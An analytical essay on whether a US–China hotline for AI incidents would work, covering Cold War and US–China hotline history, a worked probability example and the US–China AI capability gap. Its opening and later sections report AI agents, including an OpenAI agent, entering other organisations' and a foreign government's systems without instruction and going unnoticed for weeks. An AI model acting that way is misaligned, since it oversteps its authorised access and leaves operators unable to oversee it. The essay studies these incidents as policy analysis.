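Google, Meta and Anthropic have reported similar incidents. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Its head of safeguards told the Australian inquiry that the company would have reported a breach "within a matter of days or sooner". That is much faster than 84 days, but it would still be too slow if a power station had gone down. Such incidents do not necessarily require hacking skill on the level of Mythos, since Kwon described the Australian breaches as "not super sophisticated".

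It is debatable whether this was a loss of control. The model acted against its operators' intentions, but nobody tried to stop it, because nobody was watching closely enough.

### The same incident between rivals

Writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on 15 November, researcher Christopher LaRoche asked what would happen if an incident like OpenAI's involved the United States and China. LaRoche argued that if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure in one of the two countries, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway". The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports this argument and adds that LaRoche thought an AI hotline could be "a step in the right direction".

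A similar incident in China would be easier to mistake for an attack, because Beijing would have less reason to trust the explanation. Australia is an American ally. OpenAI, which has commercial plans there, identified itself, though late, and Albanese could speak directly to its chief executive, Sam Altman. Albanese was angry about the delay but had little reason to suspect that Washington had sent the agent to read health statistics. A Chinese leader would have to take the word of an American company, and perhaps of the American government, and both would say much the same thing if the attack were real.

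Xiao Qian of Tsinghua gave a similar warning on 12 May, five weeks before the Medicare breach. She wrote that malfunctioning AI systems could look like deliberate attacks, and she wanted the two countries to set up ways to communicate about AI-related incidents. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* lists this among the narrow measures she preferred to a sweeping framework, which she called "unrealistic". Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* reports that by September, ahead of the Washington summit, officials from the two countries had discussed a notification system. It says the system could include telling the other government when an autonomous system had done something that government might misread as an attack.

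Both LaRoche and Xiao assume that each government would find the other's reassurance at least somewhat convincing. A US military-funded simulation from the 2010s gives some reason to doubt this. American and Chinese participants played out a maritime dispute between China and the Philippines, and the American team moved an aircraft carrier away to reassure Beijing. This alarmed the Chinese team, who thought the carrier was now better placed to launch combat operations and harder to hit. War on the Rocks' *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* uses the episode to show how suspicion can make reassurance look like a threat. However, this was only an exercise, and the Americans sent their signal by moving a ship. A phone call might have cleared up the misunderstanding, or the Chinese team might have thought the call was part of a ruse.

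### How much a call would prove

A hypothetical example can show when a call should change the listener's mind. An intruder uses an AI model from one country to breach a power grid in the other. Before any message arrives, officials in the victim country estimate a 20% chance that the other government attacked deliberately, a 30% chance that a runaway AI agent was responsible, and a 50% chance that a third party misused the model.

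They also estimate how likely the other government is to call promptly with a warning. The chance is 30% after a deliberate attack, since an attacker would sometimes call to mislead them. It is 90% after an accident with a runaway agent, and 40% after misuse by a third party, which the other government may not know about. All these figures are made up. Applied to 100 such incidents, the figures give the following numbers.

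| Cause | Incidents | Prompt call | No prompt call |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Deliberate attack | 20 | 6 | 14 |
| Runaway agent | 30 | 27 | 3 |
| Third-party misuse | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 53 | 47 |

Of the 53 cases with a call, only 6 are attacks, so if the phone rings, the probability of a deliberate attack falls from 20% to 6/53, or about 11%. If it doesn't ring, the probability rises to 14/47, or about 30%. Both results come from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence.

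Even after silence, an incident is probably not an attack. Of the 47 silent cases, 30 involve misuse by a third party, and officials who took silence as an admission of an attack would be wrong about 70% of the time.

If the attacker has thought about this and always calls, 20 of the 67 calls come from attackers, and a call raises the probability of an attack to about 30%. The same reassuring message is then a mild reason for suspicion. Between these two cases, if an attacker called as often as an innocent government does, in 47 of 80 cases or about 59%, a call would leave the probability at 20% and give the officials no information.

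A hotline message helps distinguish an accident from an attack only if honest and hostile senders would behave differently. A denial alone is weak evidence, because an attacker could easily make one too. Sharing the AI agent's logs or helping to shut it down would be harder to fake, though an attacker could still try to forge the logs.

The hotline's usefulness in this example also depends on the developer. A 90% chance of a prompt call after an accident assumes that the company notices quickly and tells its government, which OpenAI did not do in the Australian case. If the chance were 10%, the 30 accidents would produce only 3 calls. The probability of an attack would then be about 21% after a call and 20% after silence, so even a working hotline would barely help officials judge whether they were under attack.

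### Could it lead to war?

In November, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that there was still a lack of concrete scenarios in which AI errors trigger, escalate or prolong a war. He still expects AI mistakes to cost lives repeatedly, and he worries that commanders under pressure will come to rely on machine recommendations. "We should do this homework before paying a terrible price," he said. But the lack of concrete scenarios weakens any argument that moves straight from a hacked website to a nuclear exchange.

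Incidents in 2026 have included the early steps of such a scenario, each of which a sceptic could have called hypothetical a year earlier. AI agents have entered other people's systems, including a foreign government's, without being told to. A victim has been unable to tell who was responsible, and a developer has taken weeks to find out what its own model did.

The second half, in which a government answers with force, has not happened yet. Australia responded to the OpenAI incident with a task force and a parliamentary hearing. When American officials blamed hackers linked to China for the December breaches, Trump played them down. "We spy on China, they spy on us," he told Fox News. Governments are used to intrusions that steal information, and have usually tolerated them. To provoke a military response, an AI incident would probably have to do serious and visible damage, at a time of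 high tension, before anyone could explain it. None of the known cases involving runaway agents comes close. OpenAI's agent did so little damage that it went unnoticed, so no one in Canberra had to decide quickly whether to retaliate.

One reported incident came much closer to war, though it did not involve a runaway agent. According to CNN's sources, whose account Campbell (2026) relays in *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*, AI nearly led the US military to attack a Chinese ship that the military believed was carrying components for nuclear weapons. If the account is right, the error came from the Americans' own information, as in the false assessment of an adversary's intent that Jensen and Atalan described in May. A hotline would have helped only if someone in Washington had doubted that information enough to call Beijing before acting.

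Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, describe how current systems could make errors of judgement more dangerous by speeding up escalation and flooding leaders with information during a crisis. This makes Liao's worry about commanders more concrete, but it describes a general mechanism rather than the particular sequences of events he was asking for. Jiang's scenario of an exchange between automated defences is closer to such a sequence, but it does not specify which systems would be involved or why officials could not halt them.

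In May, Xiao proposed a list of narrow measures that includes joint or parallel exercises in which the United States and China work through AI risk scenarios. These exercises could show when a misunderstanding becomes hard to reverse, and whether a call at that point would change anyone's decision.

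## What hotlines do and how earlier ones performed

The third premise of the case is that a direct line would reduce the harm from an AI incident. The best evidence comes from hotlines that rival governments have already set up, including several between Washington and Beijing.

### A hotline and four things it is not

A hotline carries urgent, unplanned messages between governments. In the first hours of a crisis, a leader can use it to tell the other side what has happened, what is still unclear and what their own forces are about to do. It commits neither government to anything, and it works only if someone on the other side reads the message.

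People often confuse a hotline with a notification system, which carries messages that both sides expect. The two governments agree in advance which events to report, such as missile tests, and officials then send the notices routinely. The United States and China have had a non-binding understanding since 2014 to notify each other of major military activities. In the first hours of a crisis, a notification system helps only if the agreed list covers that kind of event. If it does, officials can send the notice quickly because the governments agreed long before to report such events.

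A regular dialogue brings the same officials together on a schedule. Under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of January 1998, American and Chinese officers meet to discuss dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a similar forum for AI and argue that such talks last when the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides get something practical out of them. A dialogue can do little in the first hours of a crisis, since the next meeting may be months away, but officials who have met may know whom to contact.

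An agreement limiting conduct sets rules for what each side may do, such as the rules for air and sea encounters that the US and Chinese militaries adopted in 2014. Such rules may prevent an incident. After an incident, they give the victim grounds for complaint but do not help it find out who was responsible.

Verification means checking, for example with satellites or inspectors, that the other side is complying with an agreement. It is usually too slow for an emergency. In the first hours, only evidence already collected is available, though that may be enough to test a claim made over a hotline.

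Officials and reporters use these terms interchangeably. In September 2026, shortly before the two governments agreed on their incident channel, Bessent said Washington had proposed a notification system for AI. *What's the US–China AI 'hotline' that Trump plans to pitch to Xi* (2026), an Al Jazeera article carried by the Dominican Republic Post, called the proposal "effectively" an AI hotline. The distinction matters because a system for routine notices could work well for years and still be useless for an incident that nobody had thought to put on the list.

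### The Moscow–Washington line

The best-known hotline has linked Washington and Moscow since 1963. It began as a teletype, a machine that prints messages typed elsewhere, and was never the red telephone shown in films.

In 1958, the economist Thomas Schelling and the magazine editor Jess Gorkin proposed a direct link between Soviet and American officials, according to *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017). President John F. Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev both liked the idea, but negotiations stalled until the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 showed how slow ordinary diplomacy was. One message from Khrushchev took more than 12 hours to process, according to *In Case of Emergency* (Maranzani, 2013). The Soviet ambassador in Washington relied on a telegraph company's messenger to collect his cables. *The U.S. and China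 Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) quotes the ambassador's recollection that the embassy could only pray the messenger would not stop on the way to chat with a girl.

Washington and Moscow signed an agreement on 20 June 1963. The *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, required each government to keep its end working continuously and deliver any message promptly to its leader. Washington would write in English and Moscow in Russian, so each side supplied the other with machines that could print its language. To send a message, the president would telephone the Pentagon, where staff typed it into a teletype and encoded it. It would reach Moscow within minutes, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *"On This Date in History" Calendar* (2024).

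The original proposal was for a telephone, but the negotiators chose text because they feared that a hasty decision, an outburst of temper or a bad translation during a live conversation could make war more likely. A written message gave the recipient time to think. It also suited leaders who made decisions collectively, as the Soviet leaders did in 1967.

The Americans wanted to keep the line for emergencies, such as a military crisis moving too fast for normal consultation. But they saw no need to list every situation in advance, according to the treaty history in FAS's *Hot Line Agreements*. A separate 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents was more specific, and required the two governments to notify each other immediately of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that could set off a nuclear weapon. Ruhl proposes a similar agreement for AI incidents.

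### June 1967

The line carried its first substantive message on 5 June 1967, the day Israel went to war with Egypt and other Arab states that the Soviet Union supported. Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin's message reached Washington at 7:59 a.m., according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, part of the US government's official record. By 10 June the two capitals had exchanged 20 messages. President Lyndon Johnson later said the exchange had helped ease the situation. Simon and Simon reviewed the messages day by day and found that he was only partly right.

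Neither leader used the line in the three weeks before the war, when an exchange might have helped to prevent it. In his first message, Kosygin expressed a general wish for peace and proposed nothing specific. He mentioned fighting between Israel and Egypt but not Jordan or Syria, which had been in the war for hours. Simon and Simon suspect that Soviet officials drafted the text before the fighting began and that the Politburo, the top Soviet leadership committee, only approved it that day, perhaps to gain time for its allies. They admit that they cannot tell from the surviving documents what Moscow intended.

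The hotline worked better the next day. Soviet media were accusing American forces of taking part in the fighting, and complaints from American diplomats had achieved little. Johnson repeated the complaint over the hotline and told Kosygin, "you know where our carriers are". Moscow then asked its own ships in the Mediterranean, which confirmed that American planes had not joined in, and the accusation disappeared from the Soviet press. Kosygin had never believed it himself, so he may have needed little persuading. But Moscow could also check Johnson's denial for itself, which made it much stronger than a bare assurance.

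On 8 June Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, in what Israel said was a mistake. Johnson told Kosygin over the hotline that American aircraft were flying towards the ship only to investigate. Kosygin first heard of the attack from this message. He passed the information on to Egypt and told Johnson he had done so. The exchange is the closest Cold War parallel to what supporters of an AI hotline hope for, because one government explained a sudden move before the other could misread it.

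Two days later, with Israeli troops advancing into Syria, Kosygin used the same line to warn that unless the fighting stopped, the Soviet Union would take the necessary actions, "including military". The Americans made no counter-threat and assured him that Israel was about to stop. Six messages passed in just over three hours before the crisis eased. Simon and Simon credit the calm American reaction more than the line itself, which had carried the ultimatum as well as the reassurance.

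The line was also faster than the Soviet government. On 6 June about ten hours passed between the Politburo's decision on a message and its transmission. Johnson's answer arrived after the two countries' ambassadors had begun meeting at the United Nations in New York, too late to change the Soviet position there. That night Kosygin told Johnson that Moscow had accepted a ceasefire resolution, which Johnson already knew. A fast line between leaders helps little if the people who supply the facts and carry out the decisions cannot keep up. In an AI incident, those people would include the developer's staff.

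### Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

Washington and Moscow built a separate system for routine notices. Under a September 1987 agreement, each opened a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in 1988. The American one is in the State Department. The centres worked around the clock and exchanged notices that treaties required, including warnings of ballistic missile launches and arrangements for inspections. Standard message formats made mistranslation and arguments between diplomats over wording less likely.

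Leaders kept the hotline for crises. The centres helped earlier, because a government that has received notice of a test launch does not have to wonder what the missile is when its radar picks it up. Daily use also confirms that the equipment works and keeps staff in practice, which a line reserved for emergencies cannot do.

In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to also use the centres to ask about cybersecurity incidents of national concern. They set up a separate secure telephone line for senior officials to manage a cyber crisis. AI incidents would need a similar division of labour. A standard notice would suit a planned test of an autonomous weapon, but senior officials would need to talk directly if an AI agent got loose in a foreign power grid.

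### The American and Chinese lines

The United States and China have much more experience setting up hotlines than using them in a crisis. Their presidents agreed on a secure telephone link in 1997, and their foreign ministers announced it in April 1998. A year later, during the Kosovo war, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which Washington said was an accident. President Bill Clinton tried to call China's leader, Jiang Zemin, who refused to speak to him for several days. In *Seatbelts for Speeders*, Freeman and McFarland (2026) trace the pattern of silence from the bombing to the present.

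On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, which had to land on the Chinese island of Hainan. Freeman and McFarland write that the American ambassador in Beijing, Joseph Prueher, could not get an answer from the foreign ministry for 12 hours. Pacific Forum's *Another "hotline" with China isn't the answer*, by Lyle Morris and Kyle Marcrum, gives the delay as 24 hours. The two figures may refer to different calls. Morris and Marcrum add that nobody used the leaders' line, so the unanswered calls are evidence of how Chinese officials act under pressure rather than of how the hotline works.

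The US and Chinese defence ministries agreed on their own hotline in February 2008, after years of American requests, and added video in 2015. They use it regularly for routine business. In December 2016 a Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea. Its crew acknowledged the Americans' radio calls but ignored their request to return the drone. Neither ministry appears to have used the hotline during the incident.

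In September 2015, President Barack Obama and Xi agreed to set up a cyber line. Officials were to use it to raise problems with requests for help against cybercrime, so it was more a channel for complaints than a line for leaders. Freeman and McFarland date its launch to 2016. There is no well-documented case of it helping in an emergency.

The clearest success came in autumn 2020, when American officials learned that the Chinese military feared a surprise attack before the US presidential election. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, used the defence link to reassure his counterpart. "If we're going to attack, I'm going to call you ahead of time," he reportedly said. The link worked partly because experts in unofficial Track 2 talks had helped bring the Chinese fear to the Pentagon's attention.

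The hotline did not work when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. Neither Milley nor Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin could reach a Chinese counterpart. The Chinese foreign ministry's announcement of 5 August cancelled talks between regional commanders, the annual defence policy talks and the maritime safety meetings, but did not mention the hotline. Some accounts, including UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, nevertheless report that Beijing suspended the hotline.

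In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked for a call over the defence link, but China's defence minister, Wei Fenghe, refused. The Chinese ministry said Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere" for dialogue. A few days later Ely Ratner, the Pentagon official responsible for the Indo-Pacific, told senators that China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) "is not answering that call" (Fortune, 2023).

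The public record probably looks worse than the full history. Ruhl points out that most crisis communications are secret, and American officials have more reason to publicise a refused call than a successful one. Even so, the hotlines failed during several of the most dangerous moments between the two countries since the 1990s.

### Contacts since 2023

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to restore military contacts, but progress has been slow. The American commander in the Indo-Pacific did not hold a call with his Chinese counterpart for the South China Sea until September 2024. Trade disputes interrupted progress in 2025, but the navies were holding their maritime safety talks again by November, according to Reuters' *US, China held maritime security talks in Hawaii, Chinese navy says*. In December, officials met in Washington for the 19th round of the defence policy talks, which Beijing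 had cancelled in 2022. The Department of War's *Readout of December 2025 U.S.-China Defense Policy Coordination Talks* dates the meeting to 15 and 16 December.

On 2 and 3 November 2026 the US and Chinese militaries' working group on crisis communication met in Washington for the fourth time, as China's defence ministry said in a statement published in Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels*. UA.News and Diário de Notícias' *China e EUA acordam reforçar comunicação militar para reduzir riscos de conflito* both called it the group's first meeting, but a Pentagon release carried by Defense-Aerospace records the first, held by video on 28 and 29 October 2020. The November meeting was the first since the Chinese foreign ministry announced on 26 September that the two countries would speed up work on a memorandum about preventing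 crises and communicating during them.

The Pentagon said the participants had discussed additional channels and ways to exchange information quickly, but gave no details. A principal director and a senior colonel led the delegations, and neither could commit their government to answering a call. The American statements after the September summit had not mentioned the memorandum, and it was still unfinished by early December. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) attributed the slow progress to differing views within the US administration.

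In late 2026 Beijing was publicising a crisis agreement, and Washington was at least partly responsible for the delay. Although this does not fit the usual American complaint, it is consistent with Freeman and McFarland's finding that China often negotiates about crisis lines after a confrontation to repair relations, then leaves the lines unused in the next confrontation.

### Why Beijing does not pick up

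One explanation is that, according to Morris and Marcrum, civilian leaders of the Communist Party must approve Chinese officers' talking points before the officers can talk. Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC's Selective Use of Military Hotlines* noted in 2024 that the defence minister, Dong Jun, had no real power to decide because he was not a member of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. Even a willing ministry must receive a request, agree to talk and fix a time before it holds the call. The procedure allows 48 hours for a response.

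Personal risk adds to the delay, because officials who deal directly with a foreign government in a crisis may be accused of being under foreign influence. Cha, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, said in The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* that people in the Chinese system try to avoid blame for mistakes and that nobody wants to report bad news to superiors.

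China's centralised, slow decision-making explains a delay better than a refusal. The Soviet leadership was also centralised and slow, yet it sent most of the opening messages in 1967. In the balloon case, the Chinese ministry gave a reason for declining, which suggests someone with authority had made a choice.

A government can also leave calls unanswered to apply pressure. Wang Xue, a Nanjing University scholar quoted by the Jamestown Foundation, writes that China deliberately refuses and delays calls "to demonstrate resolve". A 2020 PLA strategy text, *Science of Military Strategy*, advises showing strength and determination during a crisis, and RSIS (2023), a school of international studies in Singapore, infers that Beijing might see answering early as giving in. China's treatment of its neighbours also suggests that it uses silence this way. It set up a naval line with Vietnam when relations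 were good, but has ignored calls from the Philippines on an existing line when relations were bad.

Beijing also worries that a working hotline could encourage American commanders to fly surveillance planes closer to the Chinese coast, because they would know they could explain away an accident. Freeman and McFarland compare this view of hotlines to giving seat belts to speeding drivers. Tong Zhao, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, has also said that Chinese leaders fear an effective hotline could embolden the Americans. The fear has some basis, since a safety device can lead people to take more risks and the United States does want to keep flying those missions.

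China's military hotlines with India do work quickly. Battalion and brigade commanders can call each other directly at six or more points along the disputed border, without the 48-hour procedure, to deal with local scuffles under arrangements their superiors have already approved. This suggests that Beijing has no general objection to answering hotline calls, but it is weak evidence of how Chinese leaders would respond to a call about a national emergency.

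### Would an AI line go unanswered too?

Sceptics argue that China will ignore an AI hotline because it has ignored others when lives were at risk, after years spent negotiating them. Ruhl accepts this history but thinks it strengthens the case for building habits of communication before a disaster. That may be true, though decades of negotiation have not yet produced such habits.

Supporters can answer that an AI accident or a criminal's attack differs from a military encounter. When Washington calls about a surveillance flight, it is asking Beijing to help manage an activity Beijing wants to stop, whereas a call about a computer worm would give China information it needs for its own protection. In September Singer, the Track 2 organiser, called sharing such information "an obvious win for both sides". The argument has some support from 2020, when Chinese leaders feared an attack and took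 the call. An expert interviewed in the Institute for Security and Technology's *CATALINK China* (2024) said that Beijing typically prefers private, direct contact when it is truly worried about escalation.

But an incident can still be political when a government calls it an accident. Washington said the Belgrade bombing was an accident, and Chinese officials did not believe it. The 2001 collision was also unplanned. Beijing said its balloon had drifted off course by accident, yet refused to discuss the matter with Austin. In each case one country's actions had harmed or embarrassed the other, and talking meant that one side had to offer an excuse and the other had to accept it.

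If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital network, the incident would fit this pattern closely. Chinese officials might doubt the explanation that "our AI did it," want to punish Washington politically, and worry that accepting the explanation once would invite the same excuse after a deliberate attack. If a Chinese AI agent broke into an American network, the Chinese officials who knew about it would have to report an embarrassing failure to their superiors before they could warn anyone abroad.

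A government has much more reason to answer a hotline call when a criminal or terrorist group is responsible for the attack. Neither government has to apologise, and neither gains much by letting the attack continue. Beijing also has little reason to fear that a line for such warnings would license American surveillance flights. Clinton called after the bombs had fallen in Belgrade, so Beijing lost little practical help by delaying. But a worm that is still spreading does more damage every hour, and the other country may know how to stop it.

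In all these cases, a reply would still need political clearance. A common enemy might persuade Chinese leaders to approve one, but they would still have to hear about the incident and agree on what to say. The nuclear-command emergency Sisson described might leave only minutes, so forty-eight hours would be far too long.

The cyber hotline dealt with crime, on which both governments said they wanted to cooperate, but it left little public trace. It may have done useful work privately, or its narrow role in handling requests may never have tested it. Either way, it does not show that a shared interest in stopping criminals is enough to make a hotline useful.

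American officials would also have trouble interpreting an unanswered call. The Jamestown Foundation reads Chinese silence as a sign that leaders see no immediate danger of escalation. In Wang's account, it is a show of resolve. It could equally mean that officials are still waiting for instructions. In the hypothetical example of 100 incidents, which assumed that a government usually calls after an accident, silence raised the probability of a deliberate attack from 20% to about 30%. If Beijing seldom calls whatever the cause, its silence is little evidence of guilt and should leave the estimate close to 20%.

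A warning can be useful even without a reply. If Washington sends the technical details of a spreading worm, Chinese engineers can begin blocking it while their leaders decide whether to answer. This requires someone in Beijing who is on duty to read the message and has permission to pass it to the engineers.

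## Whether rivalry rules out cooperation

The fourth premise is that the rivalry between the two countries leaves room for a hotline. AFP's article, as printed by Hürriyet Daily News, warns about this directly in only one sentence, which says that with China "set on narrowing the U.S. lead" in AI, "the stakes will be high". The stronger idea, that competition could crowd out guardrails, comes from the headline. Analysts quoted by Semafor that week also doubted that Beijing would accept significant guardrails.

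AFP does not explain why a narrower American lead would make cooperation harder. There are at least three possible reasons, and some apply less to a hotline than others do.

One obstacle to cooperation is fear of slowing down. Each government may think that safety limits will hurt its own companies more than its rival's. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that keep going will overtake them. With an eight-month lead, for example, a ten-month pause would put the Americans two months behind. The fear is greater among people who expect AI systems to start improving themselves. Many researchers believe that the first company to master this could pull so far ahead that nobody would catch up, the Los Angeles Times reported in September. If they are right, even a short delay could leave a company permanently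 behind. Analysts who spoke to CBS News for *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* warned that the race could drive humanity "off a cliff".

Suspicion about motives is another obstacle. Many in Washington think Beijing wants safety talks in order to win concessions on chips. Chinese scholars such as Cai Cuihong worry that Washington uses safety as an excuse to hold China back.

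Finally, accusations of theft damage trust. A government that believes the other country's companies are stealing its technology will be slower to believe the other government's promises, and perhaps what it says over a hotline.

### How far behind China is

AFP reported Washington's view that the latest model from DeepSeek, a leading Chinese start-up, was about eight months behind the best American ones. The figure comes from an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro published on 1 May by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), a US government body that tests AI models.

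CAISI's statistical method assigns each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), so a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI fitted these values to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to five fields that ranged from mathematics to hacking. V4 came out level with OpenAI's GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The estimate is therefore the age of a comparable American model, not a prediction of how long DeepSeek would need to catch up.

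DeepSeek's own results put V4 level with American models only two months old. Most of the disagreement with CAISI's estimate comes from the choice of tests. V4 scored 96% or 97% on each of CAISI's three mathematics benchmarks, close to the best American model, but 32% on a set of difficult hacking challenges, against 71% for GPT-5.5. CAISI's estimate is probably the better one, because CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, and DeepSeek could not easily have trained on two of them. The estimate also agrees with that of Epoch AI, a research group outside government, which found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14.

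The gap between Chinese and American models narrowed over the summer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that a Chinese model released in June matched an American one from December, a gap of six months. On hacking, the gap was only four months. In July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the best public American models in one test of coding. One reaction was Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But by mid-September K3 had fallen from third to ninth in one global ranking, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

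K3 was also weaker at hacking than the headlines implied. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated network takeover, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5. It never gained full control of a target in 41 attempts to build an exploit, and those American models did so in about 20. Yet K3 completed the whole takeover in one of ten attempts, only three months after Mythos became the first model to do so, and Moonshot planned to let anyone download K3.

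Estimates from the autumn look contradictory. According to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence found that the best Chinese model was 3% behind the US on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles, down from about 9% in May. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated that the newest GLM model was as good at hacking as leading American systems had been half a year earlier. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that the gap could grow to nine months.

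These figures can all be right, because leading models that score as closely on a general test as the two did on LiveBench (81.1 and 83.4) may still differ a great deal on harder work. In 2026 the press shifted from reporting that the American lead had disappeared to reporting that China was falling behind. Measurements of the gap in months changed much less, mostly staying between four and nine.

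### Chips, copying and Manus

In December 2025 Trump slightly loosened US limits on chip sales to Chinese firms by signalling that Nvidia could sell them the H200, a powerful chip but not the company's best. The Commerce Department then reportedly issued some licences. But according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, no H200s had reportedly reached China by the time of the Beijing summit because the Communist Party was restricting purchases.

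This counts against the view that Beijing enters safety talks mainly to get American chips. Chinese leaders may have been holding out for better chips, but I think they very likely wanted to protect their own chip industry too.

 

AFP notes that China had been building up that industry in response to the controls. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said chip controls did not come up at the summit.

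The dispute over distillation is about copying. Shortly before the summit, the White House accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to take American technology, and Beijing rejected the charge. According to CSIS, three major American developers had reported such attacks. The Korea Times reported that on 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency repeated the accusation and called the copying aggressive and malicious. It is unclear how much of China's progress depends on copying. Tom's Hardware relays a report that DeepSeek is struggling with stronger American defences against distillation, which would suggest that copying had helped, but several leading Chinese laboratories deny relying on it.

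In the Manus case, China was the country trying to keep its technology. Manus makes an AI agent. Its founders started it in China and later based it in Singapore. Meta offered $2 billion for the company, but China's main economic planning agency reviewed the sale and blocked it.

The United States tightened its chip controls again on 16 November 2026. Until then, a Chinese company that could not buy the best chips could apparently rent time on them in another country. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips as data centres there served Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, now requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre in the world that will give Chinese-owned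 companies more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats an estimate that the limit equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips.

Exporters also need licences to send such chips to those four Asian countries and Brazil, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) reports that data centres already serving Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. BIS had earlier advised that renting out computing power fell outside its rules, but it now maintains that the practice has been illegal since 2023. This change will not ease Chinese companies' suspicion of American rules.

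BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this wording as a sign of disagreement within the government. Bessent, who runs the Treasury, led the American side in AI talks with China. Less than two months after the two governments agreed to set up the incident channel, his department was tightening the chip controls that Chinese diplomats most wanted relaxed.

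### McGuire's case for pressure

Washington's combination of talks and tighter controls resembles what McGuire recommended in May. He thinks Chinese leaders worry more about falling further behind the United States than about terrorists with AI models, and so treat safety talks as a way to get technology.

McGuire also argues that Chinese leaders would see any limit on their AI as a form of arms control, which they deeply distrust. Chinese military strategists have called arms control a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and have argued that concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. McGuire adds that China has a poor record of keeping its arms control commitments, and that nobody could verify an AI agreement. The Los Angeles Times reported that American officials had the same doubt in September, when Trump's team was still divided over whether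 to negotiate at all.

McGuire concludes from this that China will not accept serious limits while it believes it can catch up. He wants the United States to widen its lead until Chinese leaders fear American AI enough to bargain for limits on it. He rejects both relaxing chip controls in the hope that China will act in good faith and waiting for an AI disaster frightening enough to change minds in Beijing.

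He thinks tighter controls could extend the lead from eight months to 18 or 24, because China will produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms this year. He writes that AI capabilities are doubling every four months. At that rate, an eight-month lead is two doublings, or a fourfold gap in capability, and a 24-month lead would be six doublings, or a 64-fold gap, if both countries kept improving at the same speed.

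The description of Beijing's attitude is plausible, but the remedy is harder to accept. If fear of falling behind makes Chinese leaders uncooperative, more pressure could make them even less cooperative. McGuire argues that they will change course once catching up looks hopeless, but he does not say when that would be. His historical example does not support this argument, because by his account the Soviet Union began to negotiate seriously after a crisis, and he says nothing to suggest that a growing American lead persuaded it.

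His claims about verification are also in tension. He says an agreement would be impossible to verify today, yet expects China to comply with a later one for fear that superior American models would detect cheating. Perhaps they would, but an American government with a two-year lead might also see little reason to accept limits on its own models, and then there would be no agreement.

### What happened in 2024

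McGuire's best evidence is the official meeting in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans sent technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese sent diplomats, who complained about export controls on chips. Singer, who disagrees with McGuire about what to do next, gives nearly the same account.

McGuire thinks the Geneva meeting showed what Beijing wants from such talks, while Singer thinks the two sides simply came expecting different conversations. One meeting cannot settle which of them is right, and both accounts are American. As a former Biden official, McGuire also has some stake in the matter. Better evidence would be whom Beijing sends to a meeting where both governments have agreed in advance not to discuss chips.

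The other evidence from 2024 is Biden and Xi's November statement on human control of nuclear weapons, made six months after the Geneva talks. McGuire calls it a sensible step but probably "a class of one", because he sees no other military use of AI that both countries would willingly give up.

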